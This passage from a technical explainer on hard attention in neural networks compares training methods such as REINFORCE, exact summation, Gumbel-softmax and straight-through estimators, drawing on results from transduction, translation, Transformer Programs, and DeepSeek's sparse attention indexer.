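| Soft attention | 28.6 | 40.5 | 92.2 |
| Hard attention, exact sum | 28.2 | 41.1 | 93.6 |
| Hard attention, REINFORCE | 29.7 | 36.9 | 92.8 |
| Aharoni and Goldberg's forward-only model | 29.9 | 40.1 | 92.8 |

The hard-attention network did worse than soft attention on two of the three tasks when trained with REINFORCE, but better on all three when trained with the exact sum. The margins were small except on inflection, where the exact sum led to 18% fewer errors than soft attention. In a smaller version with 1.2 million parameters, soft attention was still slightly better on transliteration, 40.1% to 39.8%.

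Part of REINFORCE's deficit comes from a few failed runs. Wu and colleagues write that its training was unstable and that some runs seemed to get stuck. When writing Japanese names in Japanese characters, the REINFORCE model got 0.2% right, against 17.6% for the exact sum. Without that task, the gap on transliteration shrinks from 4.1 points to 2.8. Among the smaller inflection models, REINFORCE trails by 1.4 points, and nearly half of that comes from Swedish (69.6% against 88.7%) and Czech (78.2% against 92.2%).

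They also state that the exact sum won on every dataset, which is true of the averages but not of every language. REINFORCE did better at writing Arabic names in English, with 57.1% against 55.6%, and at inflecting Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, with 82.6% against 80.4%. REINFORCE can match the exact sum in some runs, but not reliably.

### One displayed alignment

Wu and colleagues also write that the hard-attention model's alignments are more interpretable. Their evidence is a plot of both models' weights for a single Finnish word. The hard-attention model's weights show a clear boundary where it writes the beginning of the word. Both models inflected the word correctly, and one example isn't enough to tell whether the difference is typical.

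A broader comparison on the pronunciation task counted non-monotonic alignments, those whose links cross, with a link wherever the weight exceeds 0.1. Of the 113,438 words in one pronunciation dictionary, 320 had crossing links under soft attention and 103 under the exact sum. Crossings are very rare in both models, and an alignment without them isn't necessarily faithful. According to *On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks*, the comparison also depends on the stage of training, because soft attention does well on interpretability at the start and hard attention does well later.

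One advantage of the exact sum, which needs no picture, is that it divides the output's probability exactly among the positions, with one term for each. In the three-token example, 82% of the correct word's probability came through token 2. Soft attention's output probability can't be divided this way, because the decoder makes a single prediction from the blend. Even with the exact sum, though, each share belongs to a vector that also reflects the neighbouring letters.

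### Forward-only alignments

In most of these tasks, the output follows the input from left to right, yet Aharoni and Goldberg's forward-only model performed worse than models that could jump around the input. Wu and Cotterell (2019), in *Exact Hard Monotonic Attention for Character-Level Transduction*, suspected the separate aligner, whose mistakes the network cannot correct. They kept the forward-only rule but had the network learn its own alignments by summing exactly over all the allowed ones.

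The brackets no longer separate, because the position selected for one symbol limits the choices for the next. But, as in the transducer, only the latest position matters and not the route to it. The program can therefore use the forward algorithm, a standard method for models with this property. It keeps one running total per position, Fᵢ(j), which is the probability that the model has output the first i symbols correctly and selected position j for the last of them. Each new total uses only the previous ones:

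Fᵢ(j) = pⱼ(i) × [ Fᵢ₋₁(1) t(1→j) + Fᵢ₋₁(2) t(2→j) + … + Fᵢ₋₁(j) t(j→j) ]

Here t(k→j) is the probability of selecting j after k. The program computes it without extra parameters by setting the selector's probabilities for all positions before k to zero and rescaling the others to sum to one.

In the two-word example, the totals after the first word are 0.035, 0.18 and 0.005. For the next word, the selector's probabilities are still 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 after token 1. After token 2 they become 0, 0.33 and 0.67, and after token 3 only token 3 can be selected. The new totals are 0.0004, 0.007 and 0.117, which sum to a probability of 0.124, compared with 0.114 without the forward-only rule. The rule helps here because it keeps the model from going back to token 1, which predicts the second word badly.

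According to Wu and Cotterell, this multiplies the computation by |x|. For 20 inputs and 10 outputs, the sum covers up to 4,000 combinations of old position, new position and output symbol instead of 200 terms. In practice the increase can be smaller, because the decoder's prediction from a position doesn't depend on the selector's previous position, so the program needs to compute it only once.

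On the inflection test, the forward-only model got 94.4% right, against 93.8% for the exact sum without the forward-only rule and 92.9% for soft attention. The rule's 0.6-point gain was statistically significant across languages. Adding parameters for how far the selector tends to move left the inflection score at 94.4% but reduced the share of wrong words in pronunciation from 29.0% to 28.2%.

Wu and Cotterell also compared single networks on development data. The forward-only model scored 94.8%, Makarov and Clematide's imitation model 94.6%, and an earlier system trained on an aligner's output 93.9%. So with plenty of data, learning alignments by exact summation did about as well as imitating a purpose-built expert, and better than learning from an aligner.

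Even with the exact sum, no efficient method finds the most probable word, because the decoder's state depends on every letter written so far. Wu and Cotterell instead pick the most probable letter at each step and continue from there.

### When the sum breaks, and when it costs too much

Many translation models of the time fed the result of attention back into the decoder's state, a design known as input feeding. With hard attention, the state at the third word then depends on the vectors selected for the first two. Different alignments lead to different states, so the sum no longer factors into brackets and must again cover all ten trillion alignments. The hard-attention captioning system of Xu and colleagues had the same feedback, which is one reason they had to sample.

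Wu and colleagues found that input feeding made all the models, including those with soft attention, worse on every letter task. Models that combined input feeding with REINFORCE did worst, scoring 89.3% on inflection. In that setup, the Finnish model got only 26.2% right and the Romanian model 47.1%. Earlier researchers had found that input feeding helps in translation, however, so it is harder to leave out there.

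Translation also has a much larger vocabulary. For every prediction, the decoder computes a score for each possible output symbol. Soft attention makes one prediction per output position, while the exact sum makes one for each pair of input and output positions. With 20 inputs, 10 outputs and an alphabet of 30 letters, that means 6,000 scores instead of 300, which is little work for a modern chip. With a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces, it means 6.4 million instead of 320,000. The layer that computes these scores was already the slowest part of a translation system, so the extra factor of |x| applies to nearly all the computation in training. Wu and colleagues judged their method impractical for translation unless that layer was approximated.

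### Translation with an inference network

Deng and colleagues kept input feeding, but their decoder receives the soft average of the input vectors from the previous step instead of the selected vector. The decoder's state is then the same for every alignment, so the sum over selections can again be computed word by word. The soft average also means that the decoder always has information about the whole sentence, so its predictions don't depend only on the selected word.

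To avoid a prediction for every input word, they used an inference network, which reads the source sentence and the complete correct translation and proposes a selection for each word. Let qⱼ be its probability for position j. The lower bound from the speech recogniser of Lawson and colleagues, taken for one word and one sample, splits into two parts:

L = Σ qⱼ log pⱼ − Σ qⱼ log(qⱼ / aⱼ)

The sum on the left needs the decoder's predictions, so the program estimates it from one sampled position. The sum on the right, which measures how far the inference network's probabilities are from the selector's, needs only those two sets of probabilities, so the program computes it exactly. The derivative of L with respect to the score of token 2 is q₂ − a₂, so training moves the selector's probabilities toward those of the inference network, which is given the correct output. This derivative is 0.5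 with the rough inference network from the speech example, which gives token 2 a probability of 0.7. With the best possible inference network it is 0.62, the same as for the exact sum.

The inference network is trained with a policy gradient, so its training still has sampling noise. As a baseline, Deng and colleagues used the log-probability that soft attention would give the correct word. In the three-token example, with the logistic decoder, this is log 0.13 = −2.05. Drawing token 2 then gives a credit of +1.95, and drawing either of the others gives −0.94. They found this baseline necessary for adequate training.

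They tested the method on German-to-English translation, using a fairly small set of sentences. All the models had the same parameters apart from the inference network, and all the hard-attention models averaged over every position when translating. The last column gives the selector's entropy, which is zero if the selector always puts all its probability on one position.

| Training objective | How the program computes it | BLEU | Entropy |
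|---|---|---|---|
| Soft attention | directly | 32.77 | 1.24 |
| Log-likelihood | exact sum | 33.29 | 0.82 |
| Bound of Xu and colleagues | every position | 31.40 | 0.05 |
| Bound of Xu and colleagues | one sample | 31.00 | 0.07 |
| Bound with inference network | every position | 33.68 | 0.54 |
| Bound with inference network | one sample | 33.30 | 0.52 |

Training on the bound of Xu and colleagues can lower the score in two ways, through the bound itself and through sampling noise. The test of Wu and colleagues does not separate these effects, but the rows for the bound do. Training on the bound with every position included, which removes the sampling noise, still scored 1.9 points below the exact sum. Sampling lowered the score by only another 0.4 points. Most of the drop therefore came from the bound, at least with such a good baseline. (Elsewhere the paper gives the sampled score as 30.42,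 which would make the noise matter more, but still less than the bound.) The entropies fit this explanation, since the bound penalizes a selector that spreads its choices, and the models trained on it became almost certain of every selection.

With the inference network, one sample per word was as good as the exact sum. On a larger English-to-German dataset, the method scored 24.98 BLEU, against 24.10 for soft attention. It did worse at answering questions about photographs, where the selector chooses among up to 36 objects. The exact sum scored 60.33 on the usual accuracy measure, soft attention 58.93, and the sampled version with an inference network 57.52. Deng and colleagues had to design that inference network specially for the task, and they list the need for a good one among the method's limits.

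The inference network also produces better alignments than the selector. In one German sentence, it corrected the selector's alignments for "actually" and "violent" because it had access to the next word of the translation. But the model doesn't use this network to translate, so these alignments describe a finished translation, not how the model produced it.

### Summing over the six best positions

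A simpler remedy is to drop most of the terms. Shankar, Garg and Sarawagi (2018), in *Surprisingly Easy Hard-Attention for Sequence to Sequence Learning*, make a prediction from each of the six positions the selector gives the highest probabilities, and add up only those six terms. Training took 20 to 30% longer than with soft attention.

Keeping too few positions harms training, as the three-token example shows. With the top two tokens, the sum is 0.215 instead of 0.22, and the gradient for token 2 is 0.18 / 0.215 − 0.20 = 0.64, almost the exact value. With only the top token, the sum is 0.035 and has no term for token 2, so that token's gradient is −0.20. Training then lowers the score of the useful token and raises the score of the token that already scores highest. Shankar and colleagues saw this effect in English-to-Vietnamese translation, where BLEU was 16.0 with one position, 25.7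 with two and 26.5 with three, and rose little with more positions.

They compared four training methods on five translation tasks. REINFORCE used six samples. The "sampled sum" also drew six positions, but put their average inside the logarithm, as the bound of Mnih and Rezende does. The table gives BLEU scores.

| | Soft attention | REINFORCE | Sampled sum | Top six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 28.6 | 25.6 | 27.8 | 29.7 |
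| English to German | 24.2 | 21.8 | 23.8 | 25.4 |
| English to Vietnamese | 26.6 | 24.3 | 26.3 | 27.4 |
| Vietnamese to English | 24.7 | 21.9 | 24.0 | 25.8 |
| Japanese to English | 18.9 | 13.1 | 18.1 | 20.6 |

The top-six sum scored highest on every task, 0.8 to 1.7 points above soft attention, and REINFORCE scored lowest. The sampled sum scored between REINFORCE and soft attention. Shankar and colleagues attribute the sampled sum's lower scores to its noisy gradient and its random draws, which often repeat a position, while the top six are always different. They could run the full sum only for English to Vietnamese, where it scored 27.1, the same as the top-six sum in that comparison.

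Averaging several predictions might help for a reason unrelated to alignment, because a mixture can express distributions that a single softmax cannot. To check, Shankar and colleagues limited models trained with six positions to one position when translating. When choosing the best word at each step, these models scored 28.4 from German to English, compared with 29.0 with six positions and 27.7 for soft attention. The order was the same on the other two tasks they tried. So these models can select one vector per word after training and still do slightly better than soft attention.

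### A transformer that samples a subset of words

Both remedies were built for recurrent networks with one selection per output word. A Transformer stacks many layers of attention, and each layer works on the results of the layers before it, so a selection in one layer changes the choices in the next. Deng and colleagues estimated that the best translation models of 2018 made the equivalent of 150 attention queries per translated word, and doubted that their approach would scale to that number.

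Indurthi, Chung and Kim (2019), in *Look Harder*, avoided most of the difficulty by using hard attention in only one layer. In the last of the decoder's six layers, a selector decides separately whether to select each source word, and the layer passes on only the vectors of the selected words. For each output word, a 20-word source sentence has about a million possible subsets, too many to sum over, so they returned to REINFORCE.

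Their reward is the BLEU score of the translation, which is a single number for a long series of selections. To spread the credit, they reward each step with the change in BLEU that its word brings:

reward at step t = BLEU(first t words) − BLEU(first t − 1 words)

If the fourth word raises the score from 0.30 to 0.35, the reward for that step is 0.05. The rewards add up to the BLEU of the finished translation, and each selection is credited only with the rewards from its own step onward. Indurthi and colleagues added a small entropy bonus and still trained the encoder and decoder with the ordinary log-likelihood.

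| | English to German | English to French |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with soft attention | 28.40 | 41.00 |
| Transformer with soft attention, also trained on BLEU | 28.75 | 41.47 |
| Transformer with hard attention in the last layer | 29.29 | 42.26 |

Some of the improvement could come from rewarding BLEU directly. The middle row, from earlier work by other researchers, suggests that this explains a little over a third of the improvement, leaving 0.54 and 0.79 points for hard attention. The systems were trained separately, and Indurthi and colleagues give no margin of error.

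The advantage over soft attention reportedly grows with sentence length, which would make sense if blending many words dilutes the few that matter. The evidence for the longest sentences is thin in German, where only 48 of about 3,000 test sentences have more than 50 words, compared with 255 in French.

The selected subset is weak evidence of which words the translation depended on, because the other five decoder layers apply soft attention to the whole source sentence, and their results reach the last layer whatever it selects.

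## Transformers that can be read as programs: training with a smooth stand-in

Indurthi and colleagues used hard attention in only one layer of a Transformer, because a selection in one layer changes the choices in the next. Relaxation means training a network with smooth approximations and switching to discrete choices at the end, which makes hard attention possible in every layer. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained Transformers this way and converted them into Python code.

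### One selection per head

In self-attention, each position in a sequence takes in information from the others. An attention head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for each position. To update a position, the head multiplies that position's query by the key of every position to get scores, which soft attention uses to blend the values. Several heads work in parallel in each layer, and a small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. The layer adds all the results to the position's vector, and the next layer repeats the process on the sums.

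With hard attention, each head copies the value of a single position. The sorting model of Friedman and colleagues has 12 such heads and handles sequences of eight tokens, so it makes 96 selections among eight positions, which gives about 5 × 10⁸⁶ combinations. Because later selections depend on earlier ones, the sum over these combinations can't be split into a product of small sums.

### A network with named variables

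In an ordinary Transformer, all heads add their outputs to the same vector, so the outputs overlap and are hard to tell apart. Friedman and colleagues keep the outputs separate. Each position starts with two variables, its token and its position number, and every head writes a new variable to its own slot.

A head learns which variables to use as the query, key and value, and a rule that pairs each possible query value with exactly one key value. For each position, the head selects the position whose key matches its query under this rule and copies the value there. If several positions match, it selects the closest one, and if none match, it selects the marker at the start of the input.

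The simplest model has two layers with one head each. Its input alternates letters and digits and ends with a letter, and the model has to output the digit that followed that letter earlier. For the input "b3c4a3c", the answer is 4. The first head matches each position to the one before it and copies the token there, so every position also stores the previous token. The second head matches each letter to a position whose stored previous token is the same letter. From the final "c", it selects the 4, because the token before the 4 is "c". The model answered every test input correctly.

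For other tasks, Friedman and colleagues added heads that count all the matching positions instead of selecting one, and feed-forward layers that act as lookup tables with two inputs. Half the heads in those models count matches and the other half use hard attention. The model adds up a weight for each possible answer from every variable and outputs the answer with the highest total. A mechanical conversion to Python turns each head into a function made of if-statements and each feed-forward layer into a table.

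### Gumbel-softmax, temperature and annealing

The head's rule and its choice of variables are discrete, so their derivatives are zero almost everywhere, as with any hard selection. Friedman and colleagues train them with the Gumbel-softmax, a smooth relaxation that Jang, Gu and Poole published in 2017.

The first step is to change how an option is drawn at random. For each option, the method draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1, computes the noise g = −log(−log u), and adds it to the option's score. It then picks the option with the highest sum. Each option is picked with exactly the probability that softmax gives it, but all the randomness is now in the noise, which doesn't depend on the network's parameters. Picking the highest sum is the only operation that still lacks a usable derivative.

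The second step replaces that operation with a softmax that has a temperature, τ:

wᵢ = exp((eᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / [ exp((e₁ + g₁)/τ) + … + exp((eₙ + gₙ)/τ) ]

In the three-token example, the scores are 1.95, 0.69 and 0. Suppose the random numbers are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5, which give noise of −0.19, 1.50 and 0.37. Adding the noise to the scores gives 1.76, 2.19 and 0.37, so a hard draw would select token 2. The table shows the weights that the relaxed version gives. The last column is the derivative of token 2's weight with respect to that token's score.

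| Temperature | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At a high temperature, the model blends its options and every option gets a gradient. At a very low temperature, the weights nearly select a single option, but the gradient vanishes for most draws. Friedman and colleagues therefore lower the temperature during training (annealing). The temperature starts at 3.0 and shrinks by a constant factor at every step until it reaches 0.01, so it falls below 1 after about a fifth of the training. After training, they remove the noise and take the highest-scoring option everywhere.

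The noise, like the temperature, seems to matter, perhaps because it rewards a network for making clear-cut choices. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) tested a network on unfamiliar combinations of operations it had learned. The full system scored 97%. Removing the Gumbel sampling from one part lowered the score to 76%, and removing it from another part lowered it to 5%. Lowering the temperature too quickly also made performance much worse.

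### Accuracy on short inputs

Friedman and colleagues tested their method on seven tasks from the inventors of RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a Transformer. The inputs had at most eight tokens, or 16 for the two bracket tasks. The original scores give the share of output symbols that are correct, so a model that gets most of an answer right still scores well. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, repeated the experiments on similar inputs, added a task on addition, and also counted fully correct answers. Their figures are for the best of 240 networks per task.

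| Task | Symbols right, 2023 | Symbols right, 2026 | Whole answers right, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a sequence | 99.79 | 99.96 | 99.79 |
| Sort a sequence | 99.83 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Count how often each token occurs | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Count the tokens that occur equally often | 98.40 | 98.41 | 97.45 |
| Check brackets of one type | 99.30 | 99.89 | 98.60 |
| Check brackets of two types | 99.09 | 99.35 | 95.75 |
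| Rank tokens by frequency | 75.69 | 82.89 | 16.45 |
| Add two numbers of one or two digits | | 75.12 | 2.73 |

The best program for ranking tokens by frequency gets five symbols in six right but only one answer in six.

Ordinary Transformers did better on most tasks, but not on those based on counting, for which Transformer Programs have purpose-built heads. When Friedman and colleagues doubled the maximum length and the number of different tokens to 16, both kinds of model got worse, but the programs declined much more. In the hardest setting, the gap was more than 50 points.

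The programs were competitive on language tasks with short sentences. A Transformer Program found the names of people, places and organisations in news reports with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 76.1, against 70.5 for an ordinary Transformer. Both models started from the same word vectors but had no further pretraining. The two were within three points of each other on four text-classification tasks, but a simple model that ignores word order was within 1.2 points of the program on three of them, so these tasks hardly test attention.

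### Whether training or design is at fault

A program that reverses sequences of any length needs only two layers with one head each. The first head finds the end of the input, a lookup table subtracts each position number from the length, and the second head copies the token at the resulting position. Friedman and colleagues trained a network of this size on 16-token inputs three times, but each time it got only about 24% of the symbols right.

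They then set the right choices by hand for both heads and for the inputs of the lookup table, and let training find the rest. Two runs reached 99.9% accuracy and the third 80.8%. When they left only the table's inputs to training, accuracy stayed at 94 to 95%. The attention heads had four hand-set parts, and leaving out any one of three of them lowered accuracy to between 14% and 44%. Training found the fourth, the first head's rule, by itself in one run and mostly found it in the other two. The network can therefore represent the solution, and the main difficulty is finding the selections.

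Lee and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to improve the ranking program. Raising the number of requested training examples from 20,000 to 50,000 lowered the average share of correct symbols from 81.8% to 69.2%. They also implemented changes from Lai-Dang and colleagues' Adaptive Transformer Programs (2025), including a smoother transition to discrete choices, and scored 65.0%.

### The model trained and the model used

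A smooth model can perform well and still yield a poor program. In one of Lee and colleagues' addition runs, the smooth model got 90.50% of the sums right after 71 passes over the training data, but the program extracted at that point got only 14.16% right. The temperature was probably still high, so the network relied on blends that the program cannot compute. After further annealing, the run ended at 56.12% accuracy.

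The outcome also varies from run to run. Lee and colleagues trained five networks to count tokens that occur equally often, this time with more examples. All five scored above 99.89% while still smooth, but their final scores were 100%, 96.9%, 92.1%, 77.3% and 32.0%.

The speech recogniser of Raffel and colleagues had a similar mismatch, but it raised the word error rate by less than one point. A Transformer Program makes selections in several layers, so one changed selection can change later ones, which may be why its performance drops so much more.

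### The straight-through estimator

The straight-through estimator removes this mismatch from the forward pass. The network makes a discrete choice and computes its output from that choice, as it will after training. In the backward pass, the training program computes the gradient as if the network had used the smooth weights. Bengio and colleagues described the idea in 2013.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Hard Retrieval Decoder Attention for Transformers*, trained a translation model in which every decoder head selects a single position. During training, each head draws a position according to the softmax weights. The choice is represented as a one-hot vector, with a one at that position and zeros elsewhere, and the gradient for this vector passes unchanged to the weights. When the trained model translates, each head takes the position with the highest score, so it can skip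 both the softmax and the weighted average.

The hard decoder scored 27.73 BLEU on English-to-German translation, against 27.55 for soft attention, and was 1.43 times as fast, translating 214.5 sentences a second instead of 150.2. On 12 other translation tasks, none of the differences in quality was statistically significant. Using hard selection in a model trained with soft attention lowered BLEU by 1.21 points, so the hard training was necessary.

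Making the encoder hard as well lowered the score to 26.60 and made the model barely faster. Xu, Liu and colleagues suggest that the encoder may need to combine more tokens than it has heads, or that its gradients may be too indirect because they arrive only through the decoder. The working version therefore keeps a soft encoder. As in the earlier translation models, this makes the model's selections poor evidence of which words it used.

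*On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the estimator to layers instead of tokens. To make a language model more efficient to run, the method keeps ordinary attention in a fixed number of layers and replaces it elsewhere with linear attention, which summarises earlier tokens in a memory of constant size. During training, it adds Gumbel noise to a score for each layer, keeps ordinary attention in the highest-scoring layers, and runs the resulting model. The gradient passes through smooth weights that sum to the number of layers that keep ordinary attention.

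An earlier version blended both kinds of attention in every layer and chose between them afterwards. The new version raised the average score on RULER, a test of long inputs, from 63.26 to 65.68. The evidence that discrete forward passes caused the improvement is mixed. In one model, returning to blended layers while still adapting the network's other parameters lowered the score from 74.46 to 44.91. Also dropping the adaptation brought the score back to 73.07, so most of the loss came from combining blended layers with adaptation.

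### Why both gradients are biased

The Gumbel-softmax and the straight-through estimator are usually less noisy than the policy gradient but, unlike it, are wrong on average. The three-token example illustrates the size of this error. Tokens 1 and 3 give the same prediction, so they are merged into one token of probability 0.8. The decoder is the logistic one from the comparison with soft attention. The gradient to estimate is that of the average log-probability of the correct word with respect to the score of token 2. Its exact value is 0.46.

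| Estimate from one sample | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, mean reward subtracted | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Gumbel-softmax, temperature 3 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Gumbel-softmax, temperature 1 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Gumbel-softmax, temperature 0.1 | 0.49 | 1.6 |
| Gumbel-softmax, temperature 0.01 | 0.46 | 5.2 |
| Straight-through estimator | 0.64 | 0.28 |

The Gumbel-softmax gives a correct gradient for a model that blends its inputs, not for one that selects among them. At a temperature of 3, the blend is so far from a selection that the gradient is little more than half its true value. At 0.01, the average gradient is right, but nearly every draw gives a gradient close to zero and a rare draw gives a huge one, so the estimate is far noisier than the policy gradient. Annealing gradually lowers the temperature, which reduces the bias but increases the noise.

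The straight-through estimator runs the model with hard selections, but only estimates the effect of selections the model did not make. When the decoder reads token 1, the slope of its output predicts that switching to token 2 would raise the log-probability by 4.88, but the true increase is 2.89. When the decoder reads token 2, the same calculation gives 0.51. These estimates would be exact only if the log-probability changed linearly between the two tokens' vectors.

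The policy gradient requires no such guess because it uses only the rewards that the model received. That is also why it needs a baseline. The other two estimates do not need one because they use the slope of the reward, which stays the same when a constant is added to the reward.

### Selecting the latest match

Some tasks call for a particular kind of selection, the most recent position that matches. Tan and colleagues (2025) proposed a relaxation for this called stick-breaking attention. It requires scores between 0 and 1, and gives position j, as seen from a later position i, the weight

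w(j) = S(j) × (1 − S(j+1)) × (1 − S(j+2)) × … × (1 − S(i−1))

The calculation goes backwards from the newest position. Each position takes a fraction of the remaining weight equal to its score and leaves the rest for older positions. If four earlier positions have scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, from oldest to newest, their weights are 0.15, 0.02, 0.72 and 0.10. The third position gets most of the weight even though the first has a higher score, because the third is more recent. If all the scores are 0 or 1, the newest position with a score of 1 gets all the weight, and the smooth and discrete models are identical. The arithmetic is the same as in the left-to-right scan of Raffel and colleagues, but runs right to left.

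Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, used this to learn planning models. STRIPS is a long-established format for planning problems that describes the world as a set of facts that are true or false. Each action has preconditions, facts that must be true beforehand, and makes some facts true and others false. The training data contained only sequences of actions labelled as possible or impossible, not the facts.

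Checking whether a sequence of actions is possible depends on the latest match. Suppose walking through a door requires the door to be open. In the sequence "open, walk, close, walk", the second walk is impossible because the latest action to affect the door closed it.

Their first network has one head for each fact. For every pair of a fact and an action, the network learns three numbers between 0 and 1, which represent whether the fact is a precondition of the action, whether the action affects the fact, and whether the action makes the fact false. If these numbers match the true rules, the network classifies every sequence correctly. A person can read the rules directly from the parameters.

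The second network is an ordinary Transformer with stick-breaking attention in place of softmax and position numbers. On five standard planning problems, it was easier to train than the first network, which is more readable but needed more data. It reached near-perfect accuracy on its training data and generalised well. Núñez-Molina and colleagues could still extract a STRIPS model from it by adding special actions representing starting and final states. Standard planning software could then use that model for starting states and goals not seen in training. Transformers without stick-breaking attention did not generalise to long sequences, but a STRIPS model extracted from one trained on shorter sequences did.

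### What hard attention can compute

*Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) summarises what is known about which languages these models can recognise. If every head selects exactly one position and the model has no position information beyond knowing what comes before and after, it can recognise exactly the star-free languages, which are the patterns that can be written with sequence, alternatives and negation but without unlimited repetition. Such a model can check that every "a" comes before every "b", but not whether the number of "a"s is odd. It can also recognise the valid action sequences of a STRIPS problem, because they are star-free. A variant that splits the weight equally among tied positions is more powerful because it can also count.

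Soft attention cannot always imitate a selection, because the small weights on other positions add up as the input grows. It comes closer when the gap between the highest score and the next one is larger. With a gap of 1 and a temperature of 1, the top position in a sequence of 1,000 can get as little as 0.3% of the weight. To guarantee it 99%, the temperature has to fall to about 0.087, or to 0.054 with a million positions. Yang and colleagues prove that soft attention can approximate any hard-attention Transformer of the tie-splitting kind with the same parameters, at a temperature not much lower than the gap. Likewise, after annealing, replacing the smooth weights with a selection is safe only where the gap is many times larger than the final temperature.

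### Reading the code

The code extracted from a Transformer Program reproduces the discrete network's computation exactly, which an attention map does not. A person can run the code, pause it at any line and change it, but it may still be hard to understand. After Friedman and colleagues removed the unreachable parts, their programs had between 160 and 892 lines. A known method for sorting uses two layers with one head each, but their best sorting program has three layers with eight heads each. They also examined a smaller sorting program, which relies partly on rules of thumb. One of its heads looks for a 1 when filling early positions in the output and for a 4 when filling later ones. If it finds that number, it makes the program more likely to write it.

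Lee and colleagues' counting program got every test example right, but when the input was seven copies of the number 4, it answered six. The code showed that the program had counted seven correctly, but seven was not among its possible answers because no training example had required it. They added examples with large counts and retrained five networks, all of which then answered every one of the 335,922 possible inputs correctly. Testing every input would work just as well on a network that nobody could read, so the benefit of readable code here was finding the cause of the mistake. A missing answer did not explain all the errors, though, since a similar network also failed on inputs that required a six.

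Lee and colleagues were less successful with the ranking programs, which have more than 2,000 lines and 96 heads and lookup tables. Given the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, one program answered 4, 4, 1 instead of 4, 3, 1. For the second place, the correct 3 was narrowly ahead, with a total of 15.89 against 15.80 for the 4. Then a head that had correctly counted four 4s subtracted 8.58 from the total for the 3 but only 1.45 from the total for the 4. They could trace this error line by line, but they could not work out how the program ranks numbers in general.

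Two projects from 2026 aim for shorter programs. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) also anneal attention to a hard selection, but each variable is a single number and each feed-forward unit has only two inputs. A search program then looks for a formula that matches each unit. For the task of telling whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1, the result simplifies to x + y − 2xy, where x and y are those bits. The extracted programs were perfect on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. The models were small, and Zhang and colleagues note that computations drawing on many positions may need more layers as the input gets longer.

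Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) avoid discrete training in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. They train ordinary soft-attention Transformers and then translate them into programs. For a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string, the direct translation has 16,201,616 lines. Removing the parts that had little effect on the output left three lines, which count how often each character occurs and output the most common one.

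This brevity sacrifices some exactness, since Huang and colleagues accept a program if it agrees with the network on at least 90% of inputs. Among networks that could handle inputs longer than those they had trained on, the method succeeded on those trained on simple algorithmic tasks and on nine of the 14 trained on formal languages. It failed on the networks that could not handle longer inputs. Huang and colleagues have not tried it on large language models, and they think a whole one is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, though parts of one might.

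## Long-context language models: a selector that imitates soft attention

Hard attention, which Transformer Programs use to make small networks readable, also reduces the computation that large language models need for long inputs. In September 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), in which each token attends to at most 2,048 earlier tokens instead of all of them. The company's report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), describes a selector that learns to imitate the soft attention of the model it belongs to.

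### What full attention costs

Each attention head scores every token against each earlier token. A text of 128K tokens (131,072) contains about 8.6 billion such pairs. DeepSeek-V3.2 has 61 layers with 128 attention heads each (Dilbaz, Krishna and colleagues, 2026, *Multi-layer Indexer*). With full attention, it would compute about 67 trillion scores for this text before generating a word, and four times as many for a text twice as long.

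Generating text is slow for a related reason. At each layer, the model stores the keys and values of all the tokens so far and has to read them all from memory for each new token.

With DSA, the last token of a 128K-token text attends to only one in 64 of the tokens before it. Over the whole text, the number of token pairs per attention head falls from 8.6 billion to about 270 million.

### A cheap score, then a list

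Each layer has a small extra network, the lightning indexer, which scores every earlier token s for the current token t:

I(t, s) = w₁ ReLU(q₁ · k) + w₂ ReLU(q₂ · k) + …

The indexer computes the weights w and the queries q from the current token's vector, and the key k from the earlier token's vector. Each term in the score comes from one indexer head. The product q · k measures how well the two tokens match, and ReLU replaces negative products with zero. If two heads have weights of 2 and 1 and products of 1.5 and −0.8, the score is 3.0. The indexer uses short vectors and 8-bit arithmetic, so a score takes far less computation than in the main attention.

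The layer uses top-k selection to keep the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. All the attention heads in the layer share this list. Each head then applies soft attention to these tokens using its own scores, so DSA combines hard selection with soft weighting.

The indexer's score only determines whether a token is on the list, and the attention heads weight the listed tokens using other parameters. The derivative of the output with respect to every indexer score is therefore zero, as with other hard selections. The top-six sum of Shankar and colleagues was easier to train in this respect because their selector's probabilities also weighted the predictions, so the six selected positions received a gradient.

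Sampling or summing over selections looks infeasible here, since the number of possible selections for one token in one layer has more than 4,500 digits. But DeepSeek already had a trained model, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, whose soft attention gives every earlier token a weight, and those weights can serve as labels for the selector.

### Copying the full model's attention

Training has two stages. In the first, the warm-up, the model keeps using full attention and DeepSeek freezes every parameter outside the indexers. For each token, the training program adds up the attention weights from all the heads and rescales the sums so that they total one. This gives a target distribution p over the earlier tokens. The indexer's own distribution q is the softmax of its scores. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far q is from p:

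D(p‖q) = p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log(p₂/q₂) + … + pₙ log(pₙ/qₙ)

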